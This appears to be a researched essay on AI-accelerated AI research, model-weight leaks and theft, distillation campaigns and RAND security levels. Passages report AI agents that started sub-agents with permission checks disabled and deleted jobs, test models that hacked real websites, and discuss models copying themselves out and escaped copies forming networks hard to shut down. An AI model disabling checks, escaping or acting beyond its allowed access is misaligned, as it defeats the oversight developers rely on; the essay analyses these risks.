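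But developers would have to give safety research enough compute, and outsiders can't see whether they do. METR had planned a check on this, but Anthropic dropped it. Developers would also have to be able to check the results. A program can measure whether new code runs faster, but it is far harder to tell whether a new training method has made a model honest or only good at seeming honest. AI has so far improved fastest at tasks with clear measures of success, which suggests that safety research could speed up less than capabilities research. A developer that used a possibly misaligned model for safety research would also have to decide whether to believe its answers.

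Another reply is that physical processes would still be slow. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even AI that surpassed people at everything might not speed up technology much, because running experiments, obtaining specialised materials and meeting regulations all take time. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports a similar argument from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, who expects the need for real-world data to be a major limit on the pace of progress.

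The time it takes to make physical things is a strong reason to doubt that entirely new weapons would appear within weeks. It is less reassuring about existing dangers, because defences such as vaccines also take time to make. Slow factories would also do little to stop hacking, mass persuasion or a model that had escaped its developer's control, since none of these requires building anything new.

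The last reply is that rivals would catch up too quickly for anyone to dominate. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models lag the best closed ones by only four months. A short lag weakens the argument about power, but it strengthens the concern about timing, because more people get dangerous abilities sooner. People who rely on rivals to prevent a takeover therefore need some other answer to the threat of engineered viruses.

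The same lag also leaves a rival further behind in capability when progress is faster. If the leader progressed ten times as fast as today, a rival four months behind would lack advances that would take more than three years at today's pace.

### How much acceleration each argument needs

The argument about timing applies even without an intelligence explosion. In the example, progress only a third faster used up the whole margin, and progress two or three times as fast left the countermeasure months late. AI probably makes Anthropic's progress on checkable tasks 1.3 to 2 times as fast as it would be without AI, so defences with little time to spare could already be too late. At that pace, though, governments could still get many of them ready in time by starting earlier or spending more.

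The argument about oversight depends more on who does the research than on how fast it goes. If AI systems did all of the research at today's pace, people could still lose their understanding of how the models work, though they would have more time to notice. If the pace tripled but people kept making the main decisions, the loss of oversight would probably be smaller. The most dangerous combination is full automation with very little time between model generations, and an intelligence explosion would probably involve both.

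The argument about power between states depends on the fastest progress. Suppose one country's AI is four months ahead of a rival's, and the leader then accelerates for a year while the rival continues at the old pace. The table gives the leader's final advantage in months of progress at the old pace.

| Leader's pace for one year (old pace = 1) | Leader's advantage at the end |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months |
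| 2 | 16 months |
| 3 | 28 months |
| 10 | 112 months |

A 16-month advantage would matter a good deal in cyberwarfare but probably wouldn't let one major power dominate another, whereas an advantage of more than nine years might. These figures probably overstate the lead, because a rival only four months behind would soon have AI that could accelerate its own research. Inside a company or a government, much slower progress could be enough for a small group to dominate, because the group might need sole control of a reliable model for only a short time.

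Even a feedback loop that fades can begin with a burst of very fast progress, so the acceleration wouldn't have to last to be catastrophic. As an early warning threshold, Davidson proposed that companies without strong protections pause once AI has doubled the pace of software progress, so that three years' worth at the 2020–2023 rate takes less than 18 months. Cotra's estimate that software progress at Anthropic has become two to three times as fast suggests that the company may have reached that point, though she used a later period than 2020–2023 as her baseline.

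### What 25 AI researchers thought

People who work on AI mostly take the danger seriously, judging by the interviews in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Field, Douglas and Krueger spoke to 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits.

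Twenty of the 25 researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse. In 17 interviews, researchers feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only six raised the concentration of power. The timing argument therefore seems to worry these researchers most, although the paper's summary lists power concentration among the most frequent concerns.

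The 20 out of 25 figure can't be generalised to the whole profession. The interviewers invited 182 people, and those who accepted may well have been the ones who found the subject important. Ten came through personal recommendations or contacts from a training programme in AI safety. Others had published on self-improving AI, though the interviewers also looked for critics. The interviews also predate the 2026 evidence of acceleration, so some researchers may have changed their minds since.

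Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. The others disagreed about how far and how fast it would go, and their views differed partly by where they worked. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path from today's systems to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles and doubted that growth would be explosive.

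Company researchers and academics each had explanations for the other group's view. Company researchers had seen earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong, and some thought academics were out of touch. One academic said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being called a crackpot. Some company researchers acknowledged that true believers tend to leave academia for the companies, and sceptics pointed out that the companies need to impress investors. These explanations could all be correct, but we can't tell from them how fast AI will improve.

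The researchers also disagreed about "red lines", meaning limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. Supporters and opponents agreed that such limits are hard to define, because a precise one, such as a score on a particular test, may have little to do with the real danger, and a vague one is hard to enforce. Almost all the researchers favoured more transparency about what companies are doing.

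Transparency would matter more if companies kept their best research models to themselves. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to do this, mainly to stay ahead of competitors and to save scarce compute for their own work. A fifth expected a public release. But three of the researchers doubted that keeping a model in-house would protect a company's lead, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and other teams make the same discoveries.

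## How model weights leak and what their holder gains

A company that keeps its best model in-house also has to stop others from copying it. The weights are a file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, and the company may not notice.

An event counts as weight leakage only if the weights themselves move and the developer did not want them to. Press reports often use "leak" or "theft" when only one of these is true.

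| Event | Weight leakage? | What the recipient gets | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider steals the weights | Yes | The full model | Only by recovering every copy |
| An employee or licensed user passes them on | Yes | The full model | Only by recovering every copy |
| A model copies itself out | Yes | The model can run unsupervised, if it finds computers | Only by shutting down every copy |
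| The developer publishes the weights | No | The full model, for everyone | No |
| A rival trains on the model's answers (distillation) | No | Part of the model's ability | It can block further requests, but the answers are gone |
| Someone steals research secrets | No | Methods, code or plans, but no model | No, though secrets go out of date |
| Someone uses the model without permission | No | Use of the model for a while | Yes, by cutting off access |

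### Known leaks, and incidents that resemble them

In the best-known leak, in early 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA language models online for anyone to download, about a week after Meta had offered them to approved researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of the company's models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites both incidents and counts at least one of them, arguably both, as the irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

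Both leaks seem to have started with people who had a legitimate copy, so nobody had to break into the developer's systems. The leaks did little visible harm, partly because models at the time couldn't do much that was dangerous. Meta itself published the weights of its model's next version.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights from 2025 or 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

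The closest reported case to a theft of weights was an incident at Anthropic in April 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reported that outsiders had gained access to a model the company considered too dangerous to release. This was unauthorised use rather than a leak, despite the headline. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's own document, describes what is probably the same incident. Contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic reported that nobody had accessed any weights, and it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. It could not have shut off the contractors' use of the models if they had copied the weights.

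OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but there is no report that they took their own weights with them, so that incident doesn't appear to have been a weight leak either.

Other thieves have gone after research secrets. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists a 2023 incident, in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, among the security lapses at leading companies. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). For a rival with its own chips and researchers, such secrets can be more useful than weights, because a good training method also improves the next model.

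### What the weights give their holder

Someone who obtains a model's weights pays only to run it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of 2023. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $1,000 buys at least 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words. Agents working on long tasks now use far more text than a chatbot did in 2024, but a thief still avoids the cost of training.

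To run the model, the holder also needs to know its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but this is a small obstacle. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it takes up much less space and many more employees need to know it. A thief might also be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

The holder also escapes the developer's monitoring. Customers of a closed model send every request to the developer's computers, so the developer can look for misuse and close accounts. Anthropic has caught several attacks on its customers' systems only by looking across many requests over time, because no single request looked harmful. It also discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that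 Anthropic would not have seen this use if those people had run the model on their own machines.

Finally, the holder can train the model further, both to remove its refusals and to make it better at a particular job, such as hacking or AI research.

Stolen weights are most valuable when the model isn't available in any other way. Anthropic's Model 2, for example, was for internal use only. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

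### What the holder still lacks

Anyone who obtains the weights still needs chips to run the model. Suppose the model takes up two terabytes, and a specialised chip has 200 gigabytes of memory. Just loading one copy then takes ten chips. A criminal group could probably rent that many, and one copy can handle several requests at once. But running the equivalent of millions of researchers takes large data centres, which only a few companies and governments have. So a leak would give a criminal group one capable assistant, or a small team of them, but could give a rival developer a large new workforce.

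The holder also doesn't get the training method or data. Nobody can reliably use the weights to reconstruct the training text or the order and settings of each training stage. If the model was trained on its developer's internal documents, though, the holder might learn some of the methods by asking it.

A weights file also doesn't contain the staff's know-how, such as which promising ideas failed and how to rescue a training run that goes wrong. The developer can use all of this to build a better model, while the stolen copy stays the same unless its holder can improve it.

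### Copying ability through a model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can also distil someone else's model by asking it a great many questions and training on the answers. The resulting model can do some of what the original does, but it isn't the same model. The rival also needs a fairly good model and some training compute to begin with. The original's safeguards are unlikely to carry over.

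In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. Just Security notes that Google had seen similar attempts to copy Gemini.

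On September 8, 2026, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, named six Chinese companies: these three, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation the core of how the six build their models and judged that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. None of the six responded to requests for comment.

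Large campaigns probably took place, since several companies and agencies have described them in detail. It is much less clear how much ability they transferred. Anthropic competes with these developers and supports restrictions on selling them chips, so it has reasons to emphasise how much they copied. The number of exchanges a rival collected also doesn't show how much its model learned from them.

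Anthropic's own experiments provide some evidence that a model improves when trained on another model's answers. The company trained basic models on transcripts of its products, with and without defences that paraphrase some of the visible reasoning. The defences clearly reduced the gains on coding and hacking tests, so training on the undefended transcripts must have produced real gains. Results in biology were mixed. Anthropic treats about 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful campaign, if they lead to a real improvement in high-risk abilities. By that standard even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have been useful, although one transcript may contain many exchanges.

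### How far open models trail closed ones

How much a thief gains also depends on what everyone can already download. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. This is an average since January, when the gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Someone who stole the best closed model would therefore get about four months' head start over someone who waited for an equally good free one.

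The real head start could be longer. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public tests with results on private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily. It concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the gap seven or eight months. But it also warned that some outside companies run open models badly, which could make the models look worse than they are. The gap also varies by ability, and in October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for hacking.

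Stealing an unreleased model would give the thief a larger lead. Model 2, which Anthropic had not released, was only 1.5 points ahead of the company's released models on Anthropic's version of the index, which Zvi equates to about a month of progress. He suspects this understates Model 2's advantage, because Anthropic may have built it for internal research rather than general use.

A short lag weakens the case for guarding weights, but open models can still do harm, and their publishers can't withdraw them if someone finds a dangerous use. Defenders can also use them. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter that open models help people find and fix security flaws. Hugging Face relied on open models to investigate the July break-in after the safeguards on closed models wrongly flagged its analysis as an attack.

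### RAND's attack routes and security levels

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry. It identified 38 routes that could bring an attacker closer to a model's weights, and grouped them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- misusing employees' login details
- undermining the system that controls access
- getting around the main security system altogether
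- attacks specific to AI, including distillation
- unusual ways of reaching data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- recruiting or pressuring people

Attackers have used the vast majority of these routes against real organisations. Strong protection in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, since flawless software won't stop an employee who takes a bribe.

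RAND also divided attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5, by skill and resources. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of an added measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | More than a password to log in |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers, never on employees' own devices |
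| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits built into the hardware on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A storage network with no connection to the outside world |

The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

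The limit on outgoing data would slow a theft because the file is so large. A two-terabyte model would take about half an hour to copy out at one gigabyte a second, but 23 days at one megabyte a second, which would give the security team far more time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would seriously hamper legitimate work.

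No security level guarantees that model weights won't be stolen, partly because attackers can try again. If a company's defences stop 95% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is about 64%.

The experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some believed SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The levels are therefore a more reliable guide to defending against criminals than against governments.

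### How well developers protect their weights in late 2026

Anthropic says its protections cover criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says they don't cover sophisticated insiders or states that use newly discovered flaws. Anthropic adds that no leading developer can yet stop such attackers. Its protections are close to SL3, though SL3 should also stop most insiders. *Closing the AI Security Gap* likewise puts leading AI companies' security broadly at SL3, which isn't enough against states.

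An earlier outside review, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, gave lower ratings. It accepted Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 and guessed that OpenAI was slightly above that level. xAI claimed that it could stop motivated thieves who didn't work for a state from stealing its key model information, which the reviewer called "very implausible". These companies may have improved since then, but SL3 is best read as a rough estimate for the strongest developers, not as a level that every developer has demonstrated.

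Even Anthropic's more modest claim is open to dispute. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the company promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which would include those at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic rents computers from all three, so their employees may have opportunities that other spies lack. People disagree about whether the promise was meant to cover this case. Outsiders also can't fully check the protections Anthropic lists. The August report describes ten, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, but Anthropic removed its caveats about six from the public version.

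A model that tried to copy itself out would face many of the same barriers as a human thief, although it would start inside the company's systems. Anthropic lists such an escape among eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, and argues that its staff would detect and contain it. Zvi isn't convinced that they could do so with future models. He points to 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake. In some runs, the models hacked real websites, and the company found out only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's incident.

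Another case from the August report supports his doubts. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a very sensitive group of computers, without any logging or automatic monitoring. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents because of the deletions. It believes the deletion was a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The incident shows that Anthropic can't assume it would notice every attempt to get the weights out, but not that an agent could have succeeded, since limits on outgoing data would still have applied.

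Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect because it keeps adding computers from suppliers whose security varies, and because attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. Better protection against distillation and misuse could also make theft more tempting to rivals who can no longer copy a model by training on its answers.

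## Whether a leaked model could let others build stronger systems quickly

A stolen model usually loses value every month, as free models catch up with it. A research accelerator, meaning a model that substantially speeds up AI research for whoever runs it, could be an exception, because a thief could use it to build something better before the free models caught up. The argument that such a leak could end in catastrophe has five premises:

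1. A research accelerator leaks, and it still speeds up research in its new holder's hands.
2. The holder has enough compute to run the model and to train successors.
3. The model adds a lot to what the holder could already do with open models.
4. The holder is more hostile than the developer, or less careful.
5. The holder benefits before the model is out of date.

If all five premises are true, someone who takes fewer precautions gets dangerous AI sooner, and everyone else has less time to prepare. The premises fit a major state with its own AI industry fairly well, but the one about compute is false for a criminal group.

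### Whether the model would speed up research elsewhere

A leak to a state is plausible. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below RAND's level three. That level of security probably wouldn't stop a determined intelligence service.

It is harder to know how well the model would work for somebody else. AI probably makes Anthropic's progress 1.3 to 2 times as fast, but Anthropic's researchers choose the ideas and recognise the good results. Nobody has measured whether a weaker team would get more or less from the same model. It might get less because it would ask worse questions, or more because the model could supply skills that Anthropic's staff already have and the team lacks. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post he calls hastily written, Banerjee imagines a future OpenAI model that makes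 research five times as fast and supposes that a thief would get the same speedup. That probably overestimates the thief's gain if the model still needs expert supervision.

This premise becomes stronger as models need less supervision. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* defines an extreme case as a danger threshold. AI agents cross it if, with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills, they could improve themselves or other systems within about a year to the point where those systems could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. Judging by METR's interviews, Anthropic's models had not reached this threshold in October 2026.

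The definition also requires that the agents do this with "little compute", but that includes anything below 100 times the compute leading developers use for training. A model could therefore cross the threshold even if only those with the resources of a state or a giant company could use it for this purpose.

### How many AI researchers a holder could run

Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading developer could run about 20 million AI researchers. Fewer chips would run proportionally fewer, so an actor with 1% of that developer's inference compute could run about 200,000 researcher-equivalents, and one with 0.01% about 2,000. These numbers are as uncertain as the original estimate, and running that many would leave no chips for experiments or training.

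To convert these shares into numbers of chips, suppose the developer has as much inference compute as Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, compare Colossus 2 with Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They used satellite images of cooling equipment and estimates of Huawei's chip sales to calculate that Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. That is about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, so Colossus 2 is equivalent to roughly 1.1 million H100s.

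| Holder | Share of the developer's compute | H100-equivalents | AI researchers it could run | Time to repeat a three-month training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 0.01% | 110 | 2,000 | 2,500 years |
| Mid-sized company | 1% | 11,000 | 200,000 | 25 years |
| State using only Horinger | 7% | 81,000 | 1.4 million | 3.5 years |

These figures are only illustrative. The last column assumes that the developer trains on 1.1 million H100-equivalents and that the holder uses all its own chips and the same methods.

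A criminal group could probably rent 110 chips, but it would run fewer than 2,000 AI researchers on them. Developers run models efficiently by processing huge numbers of requests at once across many machines, and a small group can't do this as well. The group could give the model a little more post-training, but it could never train a frontier successor from scratch. It would gain more by using the model to hack than by trying to improve it.

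A mid-sized AI company would have expert staff as well, and its AI researchers could look for ways to run the model with less computing power. If they cut the computing power needed to a tenth, the same chips would run two million AI researchers instead of 200,000. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that adding researchers eventually stops helping, because the tasks that AI can't do slow down the rest. The company would have as many chips per AI researcher as the leading developer, but it couldn't run such large experiments, and nobody knows whether small ones are enough. It would also struggle to sell access to a stolen model. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to react to a secret passphrase, which would let it recognise a stolen copy offered to the public.

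The table probably understates what a state could do, because no major state has only one data centre. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger Chinese site, possibly used by ByteDance, with about 123,000 H100-equivalents. For China as a whole, ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* gives an estimate of 2.5 to 2.8 million. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports a later estimate of 4.6 million by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which includes about a million that Chinese users reach through foreign cloud services.

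A quarter of the lowest estimate would be more than half of Colossus 2's computing capacity, enough to run about 11 million AI researchers. But China's chips belong to competing companies that have customers to serve, and ChinaTalk doubts that these companies could easily pool their chips. Running stolen weights on a foreign company's cloud would also risk revealing the theft.

Other uncertainties favour the Americans. An H100-equivalent measures how many calculations a chip can do, but running agents also depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Nvidia's newest widely used chips count as about 2.5 H100s each. In Epoch AI's model of agent work, reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), one of them does eight times as much work as an H200, which has about the same peak speed as an H100. In a test with a real model, the chip handled only about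 half the work that Epoch AI had calculated, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. American companies are also expanding quickly. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025, about 11 times the power of Horinger's chips today. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* cites an internal forecast of more than 10 gigawatts in 2027.

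### Whether compute matters more than weights

The objection that compute matters more than weights holds for criminal groups and most companies, which could use a stolen model but couldn't build a better one from scratch. It is weaker for a state that can pool its chips.

A calculation by the Institute for Progress, summarised in *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), offers some evidence that a rival can make up for missing chips. The United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, which should put its models about 13 months ahead, but they are only about 6.5 months ahead. The institute credits distillation with closing about half the gap. If that is right, a state that had the weights themselves might close more of it. But it is hard to separate the effect of copying from that of good engineering or published research, and the institute campaigns for tighter limits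 on China's access to chips.

The strength of the objection also depends on how many chips the United States lets China buy and how many are smuggled in. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's total compute at the time. A country that relies on export controls to limit the damage from a leak therefore has to enforce them before the leak happens.

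### How careful the holder would be

Someone willing to steal a model won't necessarily be reckless with it. A government that steals one has its own reasons to fear losing control of it, and may watch it closely. Developers also make mistakes, as OpenAI did when it missed warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in.

The premise is most likely to be true if the group holding the leaked model wants to cause harm, or is so far behind that it feels it has to skip safety tests. Even a group as careful as the developer could make the situation more dangerous, because its progress could make the leader afraid to slow down.

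### How a leak could shorten a pause

Suppose a follower is 12 months behind the leading developer in its ability to build models, and the leader stops building stronger models, perhaps because it has found a fault it doesn't understand. At the normal pace, the follower catches up in 12 months. If a leaked model triples the follower's pace, it catches up in 4. If the leader instead continues at the normal pace, the follower with the leaked model takes 6 months, because it gains two months on the leader every month.

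In general:

months to catch up = months behind / (follower's pace − leader's pace)

The table applies this to other cases, again with invented numbers.

| Follower's pace (normal = 1) | Leader's pace | Months to close a 12-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (paused) | 12 |
| 2 | 0 (paused) | 6 |
| 3 | 0 (paused) | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | never |

A leader that keeps developing AI would normally use the same accelerator itself, and on more chips, so the bottom two rows are more realistic than the row where the leader moves at its normal pace. A leaked accelerator is therefore mainly a threat to a leader that wants to slow down.

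The leader might also not know about the theft, and might pause for six months because it believes it is a year ahead. A follower working at triple speed would make 18 months of progress during that pause and end it six months ahead of the leader.

In these examples, the jump in pace is immediate. If the follower needed three months to set the model up, it would take six months to catch a paused leader instead of four. But the follower already has the leader's best model. If it can improve that model with more post-training, it might have a stronger one than the leader without first learning to build the original, though nobody knows how much improvement is possible this way.

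### What open models leave for a thief to gain

The examples also assume that the follower works at the normal pace until the leak, although it could already use open models. Suppose open models double the follower's pace and the leaked model would triple it. The follower would catch up with a paused leader in six months without the leak and in four with it. The leak would therefore shorten the pause by two months, compared with eight if the follower had no AI help before the leak.

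How long the advantage lasts depends on how soon open models match the stolen one. Until then, the thief makes three months of progress each month instead of two. Epoch AI estimates that open models lag by four months, which would give the thief four extra months of progress. A lag of seven or eight months would give it seven or eight. If the thief spends the first three months setting the model up, a four-month lag leaves it only one month to benefit.

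This makes the open-model objection strong when the stolen model is already public or will be soon. Similarly, Banerjee guesses that another state might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, but doubts they would be worth much if free models were only a couple of months behind.

The objection is weaker for an unreleased model that is far ahead of anything public. If rivals keep up in large part through distillation, developers that kept their best research models in-house would also stop rivals from training on those models' answers. Rivals could then fall further behind, which would make a stolen model more valuable. A thief might also use its few months' lead to build a better model for speeding up AI research, and its advantage could then continue after the stolen model was out of date.

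### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known story about a leaked model that speeds up AI research is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-writers published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. China has spies inside OpenBrain, and early in 2027 it steals Agent-2's weights and gives them to its leading AI company, DeepCent.

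Over the following months, DeepCent stays two or three months behind OpenBrain, because OpenBrain has the same model and more chips, and soon builds better models. Tighter security also makes another theft harder. This is close to the bottom row of the table, where both sides work at triple pace and the gap never closes.

The theft matters most later in the story, when OpenBrain finds signs that its newest model is misaligned. Slowing down would be more cautious, but a rival two months behind gives the people in charge a strong reason to continue, so the leak is dangerous even if the rival with the stolen model doesn't win the race.

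The story is useful for seeing how the premises fit together, but it isn't evidence for any of them. It assumes that the theft succeeds, that Agent-2 works just as well for DeepCent, and that China pools enough chips to use it. The story could be just as consistent if DeepCent had too few chips or open models were nearly as good as Agent-2, and then the theft would hardly matter. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* varies the starting point. DeepCent is more than six months behind when it steals Agent-2, so the stolen model takes it further beyond what it could have built alone.

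### Theft, publication and escape

The danger also depends on how the model gets out. Imagine the same research accelerator leaving its developer in three different ways.

If one state steals the model, that state gains a large AI workforce and can keep the theft secret. Nearly all the premises could then hold. Other countries and companies gain nothing unless the thief sells them a copy. The main danger is a race between the developer and the thief, each of which may believe the other won't slow down.

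If someone posts the weights online, every developer can use them. Banerjee considers activists more likely to do this than states, which would face diplomatic consequences for revealing that they had stolen an American model. Several trailing developers might approach the leader together, and no single one would leap past the others. A pause would then require agreement from many more companies and governments. Both defenders and attackers of computer networks would have the model.

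A model that copies itself out is already acting against its developer's wishes, so the danger doesn't depend on a hostile or careless human holder. But the model starts with no chips and has to rent or hack into them while staying unnoticed. At first it might get about as many as the criminal group's 110. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* compares such models to time bombs because they become dangerous only after months or years of improving themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that escaped models could form networks that are hard to shut down.

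An escaped model running on 110 chips would improve itself slowly, and the developer would still be running the same model on about 10,000 times as many. If the model is misaligned, the copies inside the company are therefore the more urgent problem. The escaped copies would become more dangerous if the cost of running them fell sharply, or if a state or company with plenty of chips helped them.

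### Whether research secrets are worth more

A capable rival might prefer the developer's training methods to its model weights, since a good method also improves later models. Suppose a stolen method gets three times as much out of the same chips. A state with 7% of the leader's compute could then train as if it had 21%. Anthropic cited this kind of danger as one reason for redacting parts of METR's report.

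This objection is a good argument against guarding only the weights when the likely thief is a capable developer and the model still needs people to supply the important ideas. It doesn't hold for groups that can run a model but can't train one, since they have little use for training methods. It would also be weaker if the model became good enough at research to rediscover the secrets itself. In practice, developers can't choose to protect only the weights or only the secrets. Banerjee expects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably already stolen many of the secrets.

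### When wider access would make people safer

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* also says that the spread of capable models could strengthen defences against misuse, share AI's benefits more widely and stop one group from gaining too much power. Chan and colleagues also accept that it could help preserve checks on power. If the greatest danger is that a few executives or officials will use the best AI to dominate everyone else, a leak could help by ending their monopoly.

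The argument is strongest for dangers that defenders can counter quickly, and where several groups have comparable resources. It is weak for engineered viruses, because one hostile group could cause mass deaths even if a thousand careful groups had the same model. The workshop behind *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* favoured caution about models that can rapidly improve to catastrophic levels, until someone shows that society can withstand the attacks these models make possible.

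Publishing the weights would also spread power less widely than access to the model, because running copies takes chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A university could download the same model as one of these companies, but the company could run thousands of times as many copies. Wider access to models would limit concentrated power much better if more people also had the chips to run them.

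## How this risk differs from biological, cyber and other specific dangers

A leaked research accelerator is dangerous mainly because of what its holder could build with it. In most of the dangers that AI companies test for, somebody directly uses one harmful ability that a model has. A specific-capability threat model describes how one such ability leads to catastrophe.

### A model that helps a novice make a biological weapon

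Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, works through the standard example. It has four parts:

- The actor has a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no relevant expertise.
- The model's ability is to advise this person as well as a human weapons expert could.
- The harm is the release of a catastrophic weapon. COVID-19 cost the world trillions of dollars in lost output, so Karnofsky thinks damage on that scale is plausible.
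- The safeguard is to make sure that users can't get this advice from the model and that nobody can steal its weights.

The danger is that a model could supply the skill to people who want to make such a weapon but don't know how. Suppose one person in 100,000 has the skill, one in 100,000 has the desire, and the two traits are unrelated. In a world of eight billion people, about one person has both. If anyone could get expert advice from a model, as many as 80,000 people could have both, though most of them would still lack the money, equipment or persistence.

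Karnofsky also suggests testing a model by asking novices to complete a safe laboratory task about as hard as making the weapon, and giving only some of them the model. If those with the model do no better than the rest, the model probably lacks the dangerous ability.

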